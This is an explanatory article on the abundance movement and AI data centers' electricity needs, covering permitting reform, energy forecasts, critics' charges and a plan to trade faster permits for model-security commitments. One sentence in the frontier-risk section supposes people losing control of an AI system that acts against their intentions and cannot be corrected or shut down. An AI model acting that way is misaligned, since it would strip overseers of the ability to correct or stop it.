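# AI Data Centers, Energy and the Abundance Movement

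## Abundance politics and the power needs of AI

The abundance movement is a loose set of American writers, think tanks and politicians, on the left and the right, who want government to make it easier to build housing, energy, infrastructure and new technology. They hold that the United States builds too little of these because of its own rules. Since 2024 many of them have argued that AI makes the problem urgent, because companies train and run AI models in data centers, and a large one can use as much electricity as all the homes in a big city. Their main remedy is permitting reform, which means changing laws to shorten or narrow the reviews and lawsuits a project faces before construction. One such federal law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), was signed on 3 December 2026. There is more dispute over whether treating AI mainly as a matter of power plants and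 productivity pushes aside concern about the dangers of the most capable systems.

### Who belongs to the movement

In *Varieties of Abundance*, the political scientist Steven Teles (2025) writes that members of the abundance movement share the aim of solving problems by producing more of what people need, where an older politics would divide up what already exists. They face two obstacles. The first is that people who benefit from present arrangements, such as homeowners who oppose new apartments, organize easily, while the people who would gain from change are scattered and often don't know they would gain. The second is that government has lost much of its ability to carry out complicated tasks, which abundance writers call state capacity, partly because lawmakers have loaded agencies with procedure. Many in the movement therefore want both a stronger state and fewer procedural rules.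 Teles gives the example of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the New Deal's public power company, which he thinks nobody could have built under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the 1970 law that requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they approve a project.

The movement's best-known liberal writers are Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, whose 2025 book *Abundance* popularized the name, and the columnist Matthew Yglesias. Several policy institutes turn the idea into proposals for legislators and agencies. The Institute for Progress, which opened in 2022, works on science, technology and infrastructure. Employ America works on jobs, prices and energy investment. The Niskanen Center, where Teles is a senior fellow, developed many of the policy ideas behind the book, according to its own podcast, *The prehistory, present, and future of abundance, with Steve Teles*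 (Lindsey, 2025). Groups on the right include the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank with a strong interest in technology, and the Abundance Institute, which argues for light regulation of new technologies, including AI and energy.

These groups have no common leadership or platform, and they disagree about a good deal, though some of them cooperate. The Foundation for American Innovation, the Institute for Progress and the Niskanen Center jointly hosted a conference in October 2024. Teles sorts the movement into six types, which he presents as simplified sketches rather than existing factions. Democratic socialists who want large public works are at one end, and what he calls "Dark Abundance" is near the other. Adherents of Dark Abundance care little about climate change and want vast amounts of energy, partly to power AI and keep the United States ahead of China.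 Another type, strongest in places like Seattle and Portland, wants to make clean power so cheap that coal and gas stay in the ground. These last two types would disagree about building a new gas plant for a data center.

Writers on abundance disagree about whether it is an ideology. Teles thinks it cuts across existing ideologies without being a systematic one. The journalist Jerusalem Demsas (2025), in *Don't make abundance the moderate omnicause*, calls it an ideology, but agrees with Teles that it is more than a label for centrist Democrats. One institute's position on AI therefore cannot represent the movement as a whole.

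### What a data center does with electricity

A data center is a building full of computers, called servers, that store data and run software for people elsewhere. In AI data centers, many servers carry accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Operators pack these chips tightly into racks of servers, each rack about the size of a large refrigerator. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects that by 2027 a single rack could have a peak power demand equal to that of 65 households.

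AI servers do two kinds of work. Training produces a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting it along the way. Inference runs the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory studies data center energy use with support from the Department of Energy. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that training took about 35% of the power of AI servers in 2024 and will take roughly 20% in 2030, so most of the electricity already goes to serving users. The report also assumes that training servers average 80% of their full computing capability over a year. It assumes that inference servers will reach only 20% by 2030, because operators install enough of them for the busiest hours and many sit idle the rest of the time. Both utilization figures rest largely on conversations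 with industry experts, and measured data are scarce.

Training and inference both need uninterrupted power. A training run links thousands of chips, so a fault in one part can halt the rest, and users send questions at all hours. However, according to the IEA, the load of AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, and operators are turning to batteries to smooth out the swings.

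### One gigawatt, worked through

A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment. A large nuclear reactor produces about one. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the total over a period. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses:

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours = 8.76 TWh

An average American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 830,000 homes.

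Real sites usually use less than this. When a developer announces "a gigawatt", the number often refers to the size of the grid connection it has requested. Smith and colleagues estimate that average use is around 50% of that capacity, because operators keep large reserves for breakdowns and maintenance. At that rate, the one-gigawatt site would use about 4.4 TWh a year, as much as some 420,000 homes. The laboratory's central estimate for all American data centers in 2030 is 649 TWh, which is an average draw of 74 GW and, at 50% use, would require 148 GW of grid connections. Adding up the gigawatts announced in press releases and multiplying by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, therefore gives about twice the likely consumption.

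### From a site to a running data center

A developer first needs land that the city or county will let it build on. If officials have already zoned the parcel for industry, the developer may need little more than building permits. Otherwise it has to request a rezoning or a special permit, usually with public hearings where neighbors can object. Suitable industrial land is scarce. Technology companies often work through intermediaries and nondisclosure agreements, according to Brookings' *How Advanced Industrial Zones can help states thrive in the electro-industrial economy*, so residents may not know at first who wants to build next to them.

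Interconnection comes next. This is the process of studying and approving a power plant's or large customer's connection to the grid. Data centers have so far generally bought their power from the local utility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026). The utility's engineers determine whether existing lines and substations can carry the new load and, if not, what the utility must add. A single data center often needs a new substation. Ratepayers, the households and businesses the utility serves, can end up paying part of the cost of such upgrades.

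A data center needs a power supply as well as a grid connection. If the utility has spare generating capacity, it can serve the site from existing plants. If not, someone has to build a new plant, which needs its own land, permits and interconnection study. The developer can also generate power on site, either while waiting for a grid connection or instead of one, though the IEA finds that most data centers prefer to be connected. If the power comes from far away, the region may also need new high-voltage transmission lines. These lines cross many properties and sometimes several states, and the data center's developer typically has no control over the process of getting them built.

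Some of these steps run in parallel. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that an American project takes about 24 months on average from approval to running chips, with the fast ones mostly in places like Texas. It also models the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center worth roughly $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay reduced that value by about $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity reduced it by $441 million. The authors call their conclusions tentative, since much of the relevant data is secret and the model needs many contestable assumptions. But if they are even roughly right, the companies will pay a great deal for speed, which gives them a strong interest in the rules the abundance movement had been attacking on other grounds.

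### Where federal review comes in

NEPA applies to decisions by federal agencies, so a private project falls under it only if it needs a federal permit, uses federal land or takes enough federal money to give an agency substantial control. Many data centers need no NEPA review because companies build them on private land with their own money and do not need a federal permit, such as one to fill in wetlands. If a company wants to build on federal land, the agency that manages the land must approve the project and may first have to amend its land-use plan. That amendment triggers its own NEPA review, according to the legal site LexBlog.

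The infrastructure that serves a data center requires NEPA review more often than the data center itself does. An interstate gas pipeline needs a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which must study the environmental effects before granting one. States approve most power lines, but a line that crosses a national forest or other federal land needs permission from the agency that manages the land. No federal requirement covers all of these projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*, and state requirements may be broader than federal ones.

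When NEPA applies, the depth of the review varies. An agency can place routine projects in a "categorical exclusion", which requires no detailed study. It can also write a shorter environmental assessment to determine whether the effects are likely to be significant. If they are, it must prepare a full environmental impact statement. NEPA does not forbid an agency from approving a harmful project, but opponents can sue, arguing that the study was inadequate, and a court may send the decision back to the agency. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued its first major NEPA opinion in over two decades, and the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its NEPA regulations. Beveridge & Diamond's *Shifts in NEPA Affecting Data Center Development* says these changes could speed up reviews, but lawsuits over the agencies' new procedures could also cause delays.

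This limits what Congress can achieve by amending NEPA. A shorter review may bring a pipeline into service sooner, but it doesn't help a developer whose county has refused a rezoning or whose utility has no substation available.

### The scale of demand and spending

The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. In April 2026, the agency projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. By November its projection was roughly 1,000 TWh, under a scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The agency's 2025 projection of 945 TWh is slightly more than Japan's total electricity consumption, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025).

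Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers in the United States used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They estimate growth of 22% in 2025, which implies about 234 TWh. Their central estimate for 2030 is 11.8% of national consumption. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) gives a range of 9% to 17%, depending on how many planned projects get built.

Forecasts this far apart make it hard to decide now whether to build a power plant. The laboratory's range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh, a gap larger than the total electricity American data centers used in 2025. Its central figure is well above the roughly 430 TWh that the IEA projected for the country in early 2025. That figure may be too high because it counts all the custom-designed AI chips shipped worldwide as if they were in the United States, since nobody publishes how many go elsewhere. But the total would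 be a fifth higher if inference servers work harder or draw more power while idle than the laboratory assumes. Data centers account for only about a third of the growth in American electricity use that these estimates imply between 2024 and 2030, so the case for building more power does not depend on AI alone.

Investment in data centers is growing faster than their electricity use. Capital spending by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise another 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the American companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US economic output, and that worldwide spending on data centers will reach almost $1 trillion. The companies can no longer fund all of this themselves and need outside investors. A fall in the markets could therefore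 slow construction and the growth in demand for power.

### Frontier risk and safety rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier risk is the danger of very large harm from them. Someone might use a model to help make a biological weapon or attack the computers that run a power grid. A hostile government might steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, and run it without the developer's safeguards. People might also lose control of a system, so that it acts against their intentions and they cannot correct it or shut it down. The term does not cover noise, water use or electricity bills, though these matter to people who live near data centers.

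Safety rules are laws or binding conditions aimed at frontier risk. A legislature might require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, disclose the results, report serious incidents or guard the weights against theft. A government can also attach such terms to something a company wants, such as a lease on federal land. Voluntary promises that a company can withdraw are not safety rules. The same people can favor both safety rules and faster construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ask for fast-track review of qualifying data centers and for common incident-reporting standards among democracies, though they say they aim to change where construction happens, not to speed it up overall.

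## 2021 to 2025: How abundance writers took up AI

The first abundance writers had little interest in AI. They published their early essays during the COVID-19 pandemic, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and mainly wanted more housing, clean energy and medicine. Abundance writers took up AI a few years later, when data centers began to push up demand for electricity.

### The founding essays

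In September 2021, the New York Times published Ezra Klein's column on "supply-side progressivism," which Ionescu summarizes in *The Emergence of Supply-Side Progressivism* (2021). Klein thought progressives mostly try to help people by giving them money, or vouchers that work like money, to buy what they need. He thought they take less interest in whether anyone produces enough of it, which leads to scarcity in housing and higher education. Klein wanted a movement that cared about innovation as much as affordability, and saw a start in President Biden's plans to spend on renewable energy, batteries and low-carbon transport. AI came up in a list of technologies Klein took from Aaron Bastani's book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, which also included asteroid mining and meat grown from cells.

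Derek Thompson introduced the phrase "abundance agenda" in a January 2022 Atlantic essay prompted by the shortage of COVID tests. In a passage reprinted by The Democratic Strategist, he argues that the shortage was typical of the country. Americans said they wanted to stop climate change, he wrote, yet even liberal states were closing nuclear plants and protesting solar projects. They called housing a human right while the richest cities made it very hard to build. Thompson later added masks, vaccines, cars and baby formula to the list of shortages. In Publishers Weekly's *A Path Forward for Liberals*, an interview about the book he wrote with Klein, Thompson recalls that in 2022 he was thinking mainly about medical supplies, housing and energy.

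Within three years the essay had led to a network of think tanks, conferences and newsletters, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will Anyone Vote for Abundance?* (2024). AI was still not central. Even after the book came out, the Niskanen Center listed the movement's "Big Three" concerns as housing, energy and transportation.

### Electricity demand starts to grow

When Klein and Thompson wrote these essays, the case for building power plants was mostly about climate. Americans' electricity use had been roughly flat for about two decades, because more efficient lights, appliances and factories offset the growth of the population and economy. A new solar farm would therefore mainly replace power from coal and gas.

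Then electricity demand began to rise, partly because of new factories, electric vehicles and data centers. *AI's Energy Impact Is Still Small* (Samaras, Strubell and Krishnan, 2025) puts data centers' share of American electricity use at 1.9% in 2018 and 4.4% at the time of writing. The Atlantic Council's *To win the AI race, the US needs an all-of-the-above energy strategy* (2025) cites an EPRI forecast in which the share reaches about 9% by 2030. That was EPRI's highest scenario at the time, but it is now the low end of the institute's range.

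*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, starts from the premise that electricity limits American computing capacity more than anything else. Its goal is American dominance in AI, and for that purpose a gas plant is as useful as a solar farm if it opens soon enough. Abundance writers thus gained allies in foreign policy institutes who wanted faster construction but did not necessarily care about climate change. Their own argument also became harder to make, because in a growing power system a new solar farm may add to the power from coal and gas rather than replace it.

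### AI in the book *Abundance*

Klein and Thompson (2025) open *Abundance* with an imagined morning in 2050. Solar, wind, nuclear and geothermal plants supply power so cheap that it hardly shows up on the monthly bill (page 1). AI has helped shorten the working week. Most people finish in a few days what used to take a full week, and earn no less (page 3). Klein and Thompson also credit labor rights and economic reforms for this change. They write that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity, "and so its profits are shared", but don't say whether this happens through a tax, public ownership or something else.

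Karpf, in *"Abundance" is a book for an alternate timeline*, complains that Klein and Thompson mostly avoid the question of how to keep the owners of capital in check. Arc's reviewer, in *Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, Strangers in a Strange Land*, writes that the future in the book runs on AI and seems to have no politics, but accepts that the two mean it as a provocation and not a blueprint.

Klein and Thompson explain productivity on pages 12 and 13, and AI plays no part in their account. An economy can grow by adding people or natural resources. After that it has to produce more with what it has, which takes new ideas and new technology. They imagine a New Yorker who falls asleep in 1875 and wakes in 1905 to skyscrapers, cars and airplanes. Someone who slept from 1990 to 2020 would marvel at the smartphones but find the physical world much the same. Computers improved enormously in those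 30 years but housing and transport did not, which gives some reason to doubt that AI will bring abundance by itself.

The other early mentions of AI are brief. The authors return to Bastani's list on page 13. On page 14, they include AI that adapts to children who learn differently among several inventions that they think markets may not supply without government help. On page 28, they ask why nearly all the leading AI companies outside China are on a short stretch of the California coast, when their algorithms run on "off-site server farms" and the staff could work anywhere. They answer that engineers learn from each other in person, which supports the book's case for building more homes in expensive cities. They don't discuss here how the server farms get their electricity.

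Neither the introduction nor the first pages of chapter 1 connect AI with a need for more power plants. The closest they come to discussing AI's dangers is a warning on page 13 that, without just policies and institutions, technologies such as AI could become "accelerators of inequality and despair." That warning doesn't cover frontier risk, which both authors have discussed elsewhere. In *The Missing Tech Case for How We Create an Era of Abundance*, Leyden complains that the book makes too little of AI. Leyden doubts that political reform will be enough and expects AI to make many scarce things cheap.

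Klein did connect AI with permits that month, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025). He said AI will first produce much more of something, and the extra output will overwhelm a choke point elsewhere. AI might design many promising drugs, but people would still have to test them on animals and patients. It might also find better materials for solar panels or better ways to drill for geothermal heat, and then the government's ability to issue permits would matter more. The more common argument, which the Institute for Progress had already made in its *Compute in America* series, starts from what AI consumes rather than what it produces.

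### From AI to permitting reform

Put together, the case for linking AI to the older abundance program has four premises:

1. AI will make the economy more productive.
2. AI needs much more electricity.
3. Legal rules slow down the construction of power plants and power lines.
4. Changing those rules for the sake of AI would also speed up clean energy and housing.

If all four are true, someone who cares only about rents or the climate has a reason to support the permitting reform that AI companies want.

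Klein's choke points are a reason for caution about productivity. If AI proposes ten times as many good molecules but the number of clinical trials stays the same, few of the extra drugs will reach patients. AI models have become far more capable since 2025, so there is more to gain. But this reasoning supports reforming drug trials, and other processes that put AI's results to use, at least as much as it supports faster power for data centers. Higher productivity also doesn't guarantee the short working week of 2050, which would take the labor rights and economic reforms that the book's opening mentions only in passing.

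How much power AI needs came into dispute in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model that could match leading American ones, apparently with far less computing. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, took this as evidence that developers can make progress without enormous data centers. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* argues instead that cheaper AI opens up new uses, so total demand for computing keeps rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a 19th-century writer who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. As evidence, the paper cites Stargate, the huge data center venture that OpenAI and its partners announced around the time of R1's release. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers' electricity use kept growing fast in 2025, so CSIS has been right so far. Still,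 "needs" here means what the companies' plans require, and the AI Now Institute is correct that those companies chose to build ever larger models.

The oldest part of the argument is that rules slow down power projects. Klein and Thompson point out that the United States started and finished only three new nuclear reactors between 1973 and 2024 (page 15), and they blame the federal government for weighing the risks badly. They also criticized NEPA in a talk at the Long Now Foundation on 27 March 2025. Thompson said that the Clean Air Act regulates an outcome, such as how much pollution may leave a tailpipe, while NEPA regulates a process that anyone who wants to stop a project can draw out. Klein's example was New York's plan to charge drivers for entering Manhattan, which spent more than three years in environmental assessment even though it would reduce traffic.

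In *Why Big Oil and Big Tech Are Big Fans of Abundance* (The Sling, 2025), Kenny Stancil of the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, disputes the emphasis on NEPA. He writes that the backlog of projects waiting for a grid connection is a far greater obstacle to renewable energy. Interconnection has rules too, so this doesn't refute the general claim about regulation. But even if Congress shortened every environmental review, a finished solar farm could still have to wait for its connection.

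Klein told Cowen that the most troubling objection to the abundance agenda was that removing procedures such as hearings and lawsuits takes away people's means of objecting to projects that will harm them. He argued in defense of the agenda that the people who use these procedures are unrepresentative. The neighbors of a planned apartment block turn up, but its future tenants can't, and lobbyists understand public comment periods better than the public does. He concluded that the government has to strike a balance, and that it is hard to know where.

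### Does reform for data centers help anything else?

Which energy projects benefit depends on the reform. A general change to NEPA, or to lawsuits brought under it, would help solar farms, transmission lines and gas pipelines that need a federal decision. Developers expected solar, wind and batteries to provide about 93% of the generating capacity added in the United States in 2025, so clean power could gain a good deal from faster decisions if agencies treated every kind of project alike.

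A fast track for data centers alone does not help other energy projects unless the developer also has to pay for a power line that others can use. In April 2025 the Department of Energy announced 16 federal sites where companies could build data centers quickly, but quick approval at one of those sites does not by itself help a wind farm in the next county.

Some general reforms would favor data centers in practice. Stancil describes a proposal in the House Republicans' 2025 budget bill to let any developer pay a fee for a faster environmental review that opponents could not challenge in court. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a cost of delay so high that a data center developer would pay almost any plausible fee. A small solar company or a nonprofit housing developer might not be able to afford one.

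Housing stands to gain least because city zoning and state law block far more apartments than NEPA does, as the California stories in Klein and Thompson's book and talks suggest. At the Long Now event, Klein described the state's campaign to let people build a small second home on land they already own. Cities used loopholes in the first law, and the legislature had to keep passing new bills for 10 or 15 years. These homes now make up one in five built in California. Since even laws written to allow small homes took that long to work, a federal law about power plants is unlikely to get apartments built.

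AI companies bring money and urgency to a coalition that had little of either, and they could help pass general reforms that housing and climate advocates never had the votes for. But once a company has its own exemption, it has less reason to keep lobbying for those reforms.

### AI Now's charge: a convenient tool

The AI Now Institute published its critique of the abundance agenda in 2025, as part of an argument that the current course of AI is not inevitable. It argues that a handful of companies have bet on ever larger models and now want the government to reduce their risk by helping with chips, data center approvals and energy. Seven large technology companies make up more than 30% of the value of the S&P 500, so investors and politicians have reason to fear a collapse. AI Now compares the resulting support to the bailouts of banks and carmakers, except that it considers AI's value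 to the public unproven.

AI Now calls the abundance agenda "a very convenient tool for big AI to justify expanding its energy needs". It sees an "uneasy alliance" between abundance advocates and people who want to cut regulation to produce more coal and gas, even though the advocates might be expected to object to data centers for using renewable power that could have replaced fossil fuels. It cites an April 2025 House hearing at which legislators disparaged renewables and pointed out that China runs its AI on coal, and an order President Trump issued that month that used data centers to justify more coal mining. It adds that abundance advocates who distrust the climate movement have not taken such concerns seriously.

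This is good evidence that the two groups share interests, but weaker evidence for AI Now's further claim that technology companies are using the abundance movement to get subsidies and energy. The institute quotes no company making an abundance argument, and the companies would want more electricity even without Klein and Thompson's writing. AI Now writes only that the agenda "potentially converges" with the fossil fuel camp.

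Klein and Thompson had answered part of the charge before AI Now made it. They write that they do not want "an omnidirectional moreness" (page 19) and that the need to cut carbon emissions is a large part of why they wrote the book (page 16). At the Long Now event, Klein said that economic growth from new coal plants would be bad and that government should tie technology to a social purpose. AI Now acknowledges that the book aims to cut the country's reliance on fossil fuels from 60% to almost nothing. These statements do not settle who should get clean power while it is scarce. The abundance movement's natural answer is to build enough for everyone, which works only if the supply of clean power grows faster than data centers' demand for it.

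### The Revolving Door Project's charge: cover for fossil fuels

In The Sling, Stancil argues that AI, cryptocurrency and fossil fuels should be understood as a single process under Trump. On the first day of his second term, Trump declared a national energy emergency and revoked a Biden-era order on the safe development of AI. Three days later he ordered barriers to AI innovation removed. Energy Secretary Chris Wright promised to replace "energy scarcity with energy abundance" by cutting red tape. Yet companies canceled or delayed more than $14 billion of clean energy projects in the first months of 2025, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum derailed offshore wind farms. Stancil concludes that technology companies have given the oil and gas industry a "lifeline" by inventing a need for more power. The pipeline company Energy Transfer had received requests to supply gas to 70 new data centers,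 75% more than when Trump took office.

Stancil also names people and groups in the movement, including Matthew Yglesias, who had praised Burgum early on. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, cited Burgum, Wright and Trump as good examples when it announced a $120 million fund for abundance and growth. The Abundance Institute was urging Congress to override state AI laws and speed up energy permits. Stancil wants the government to end subsidies for polluters and phase out fossil fuel production, even if that delays data centers.

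Data centers have led to new gas plants. According to New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026), the utility Entergy is building three in Louisiana to power one data center for Meta. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites a forecast that data center emissions will triple by 2035. The growth in 2025 shows that the demand was real, but some of the numbers in circulation were absurd. Stancil quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, telling the April hearing that the industry's share of electricity would go from 3% to 99%. (Schmidt may have meant 9%, which would match EPRI's forecast.) Requests to a pipeline company also don't reliably predict consumption, because a developer can approach several suppliers about one site and then build nothing.

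Trump had reasons to favor oil and gas apart from the abundance movement, including the nearly $100 million that Stancil reports he received from fossil fuel interests in the 2024 campaign. At the Long Now event, held before Stancil's article appeared, Thompson called Trump a "foil" for the book because he complains of scarcity and then makes it worse, for example with tariffs on the Canadian lumber that American builders use. That fairly describes how Trump differs from the book, but it is less convincing for the movement, which includes what Teles calls Dark Abundance and wants allies in both parties. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* emphasizes that one speaker at the movement's 2025 conference had called for "deportation abundance".

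Liberals in the movement have a more substantial reply, which is that renewables are cheaper than fossil fuels and will win if the government stops holding them up. Stancil answers that the competition was unfair because the government was speeding up gas and blocking wind. Officials can favor one fuel even when the law they apply is neutral. An abundance advocate could respond with a kind of permitting reform that makes it harder for officials to refuse or cancel permits for projects they dislike. It would protect wind farms from Trump's appointees, and gas plants from the appointees of a president who wanted to phase them out.

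## 2024 to 2025: Faster permits in exchange for security

Between June 2024 and early 2025, the Institute for Progress developed a plan to speed up permits so that AI companies could get electricity sooner if they protected their models from foreign spies. President Biden put a version of it into an executive order in January 2025. President Trump revoked that order six months later and offered faster permits without the conditions.

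### Why the institute expected 5-gigawatt sites

The Institute for Progress' *Compute in America* (2024) is a three-part series by Brian Potter, Tim Fist and Arnab Datta, who also works for Employ America. Its goals are to build AI's computing infrastructure in the United States, power it with new energy technologies, and find better ways to protect AI models from theft.

The forecast of very large sites is based on growth in the computation developers use to train the most capable models, which had doubled about every six months since 2010. This growth requires more and more chips, which developers link into clusters, groups of computers that can work on the same task. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 chips that drew about 30 megawatts. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a supercomputer for as early as 2028 that would draw up to 5 gigawatts, about 167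 times as much power. The biggest clusters running in early 2025 were about a fiftieth the size of the planned supercomputer.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar forecast in *Build AI in America* (July 2025). It anticipated using a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. A handful of American companies would need similar sites, bringing the total for training the most capable models to 20 to 25 GW. Many experts expected inference to need at least as much again, and Anthropic concluded that AI in the United States would require at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. It checked this against outside forecasts of 80 to 117 GW for AI worldwide. The United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use, which would put its share at roughly 40 to 58 GW.

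Anthropic had an interest in a high number because it wanted faster permits, but 50 GW is roughly consistent with independent work. Smith and colleagues' central estimate is that all American data centers will draw an average of 74 GW in 2030. They disagree with Anthropic more about how the power will be used. They assume that training will take only about 20% of AI servers' power by 2030, while Anthropic's figures imply nearly half in 2028. If Smith and colleagues are right, most of the new demand will come from inference, which companies can spread over many smaller sites near their users. A plan for a few enormous training sites would then address less of the problem than the institute thought.

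### Why power was the main obstacle

Electricity is a small part of what an AI data center costs. The Institute for Progress put the capital cost of a data center using Nvidia's H100 chip at about $45,000 per chip. Over a working life of four years, that is $11,250 a year. The chip draws up to 700 watts. The institute assumed that it runs at 80% of that on average and that cooling and other equipment add a quarter, so the two adjustments cancel out:

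700 W × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours ≈ 6,130 kilowatt-hours a year

At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, this costs $552, or about 5% of the capital cost. A company could pay double for electricity with little effect on its total costs, but it loses a lot of money if its chips sit idle. It therefore wants power around the clock, either from plants that don't depend on the weather or from plants that do, with enough batteries to cover the gaps.

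That much power is hard to get at any price. In the second part of the series, from October 2024, the Institute for Progress called new power capacity the key technological barrier to building 5 GW clusters within five years. A new transmission line took ten years on average, and builders were completing about 500 miles of line a year, down from 4,000 in 2013. The largest maker of gas turbines had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Keeping open the 35 GW of coal plants due to retire by the end of 2029 would cause a great deal of pollution and still not meet the whole need. The institute thought on-site generation was the most realistic option because it avoids the wait for new transmission lines.

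Newer kinds of power plant, such as small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal wells, were hard to finance because nobody knew what the first ones would cost. NuScale, the first company to get American approval for a small reactor design, had agreed to sell power to a group of utilities in Utah. When interest rates and the price of materials rose, NuScale asked for about 50% more per unit of electricity, and the utilities withdrew. The institute concluded that the government should take on some of this risk.

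### What the government would give

The institute published its full plan in early 2025, shortly after Biden's order. It proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where the federal government would help companies quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW. Over time the zones would hold tens or hundreds of gigawatts. Since a training cluster doesn't have to be near its users, the government could choose places where building is easiest, such as federal land, the sites of nuclear plants or retiring coal plants, and areas with good geothermal resources. An "AI data center czar" in the White House would coordinate the agencies.

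Anthropic explains the appeal of federal land more directly than the institute does. A project there avoids state and local zoning, which stops many energy projects, but must go through a NEPA review. Anthropic considers this a good trade for a developer because the federal government can speed up its own reviews but has little power over county reviews.

The institute proposed several ways to shorten those reviews. The most modest would create categorical exclusions for early work that does little or no harm, such as design, site studies and ordering materials. A small-reactor developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on this work before receiving any of its federal loan, because the Department of Energy can't pay out until the NEPA review is finished. With an exclusion, the department could release the money in stages.

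Other proposals rely on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of the economy for national defense. Title III allows the president to make loans "without regard to the limitations of existing law." The institute thought this might let agencies waive NEPA for the most important data centers and even override local zoning. It acknowledged that agencies had always done NEPA reviews for projects under the act and that federal regulations required them to. It also suggested classifying sensitive details of the environmental reviews, so that opponents would find it hard to sue. This is much more drastic than shortening a review. Klein had worried about removing people's means of objecting to harmful projects, and secrecy would make it hard for a power plant's neighbors to challenge its environmental review.

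Title I of the same act lets the president require suppliers to fill certain orders first, so the government could put data centers ahead of other buyers of gas turbines, transformers and switchgear. If factories can't make more turbines, though, utilities would have to wait longer for theirs. The institute hoped to ease the shortage by also giving priority to parts and raw materials, such as the special steel in transformers. Title III loans would help pay for new kinds of power plants.

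### What the companies would give, and who would check

In return, companies that build, operate or use the clusters would have to invest in enough security to withstand the most capable attackers, the hacking groups of hostile governments. The requirements would cover computer networks, chips, suppliers and staff.

The institute listed existing standards as a starting point but said they would not be enough, because none was designed to protect AI data centers against foreign governments. The plan therefore also called for agencies to write better ones. The listed standards include the highest level of the Defense Department's certification for contractors, a federal model for limiting each user to the files and systems they need, and several standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards.

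Federal agencies would help the companies with security. In the short version of the plan, rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Fist names the National Security Agency, the CIA, the FBI and the military's Cyber Command among them. They would advise on data center design, screen employees with access to sensitive material, protect equipment shipments, and set up a "red team" that tries to break in and reports the weaknesses it finds.

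This explains fairly well who would check, but it is less clear what would happen to a company that failed the check. The institute pointed to the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, which lets the Commerce Department demand regular reports and take back money. That works for a loan, but a fast permit is harder to take back once the company has built its data center. The government would do better to check the security plans before granting the permit and to withhold something valuable, such as part of the loan, until the red team is satisfied.

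### Why neither of two firms pays for security alone

The institute thought companies were spending too little on security because of a market failure. If a hostile government steals a model, the whole country may suffer, but the developer bears only part of the loss. Money and time spent on security also put the developer behind competitors that are racing to build better models.

Suppose that two firms would each make $1,000 million if neither paid for strong security. Security costs $200 million. A firm that pays while its rival doesn't also loses $250 million of business, which goes to the rival. For simplicity, the firms ignore the risk of theft. These numbers are invented, but the value of a fast permit can come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who estimated that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data center about $543 million. Rounded to $540 million, that gives the following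 profits for one of the firms, in millions of dollars:

| The firm's choice | If its rival skips security | If its rival pays for security |
|---|---|---|
| Skip security | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Pay for security, with no fast permit | 550 | 800 |
| Pay for security and get a permit one year sooner | 1,090 | 1,340 |

Without the offer of a fast permit, the firm makes $450 million more by skipping security, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so neither pays for security. If the government gives fast permits only to firms that pay for it, each firm is $90 million better off paying, whatever its rival does, so both pay.

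The exchange works because the permit is worth more than the $450 million that a firm gives up. It would fail if strong security cost much more, which is possible. The institute cites a study by the research organization RAND, which found that protection against the best attackers would take far more investment than companies were on course to make. The exchange would also fail for a company that can build on private land in Texas without a federal permit, since it has nothing to gain from a faster one. It would fail too if the government gave fast permits to everybody, because a firm that skipped security would then make $1,540 million when its rival did the same, while a firm that paid for security would still make only $1,090 million.

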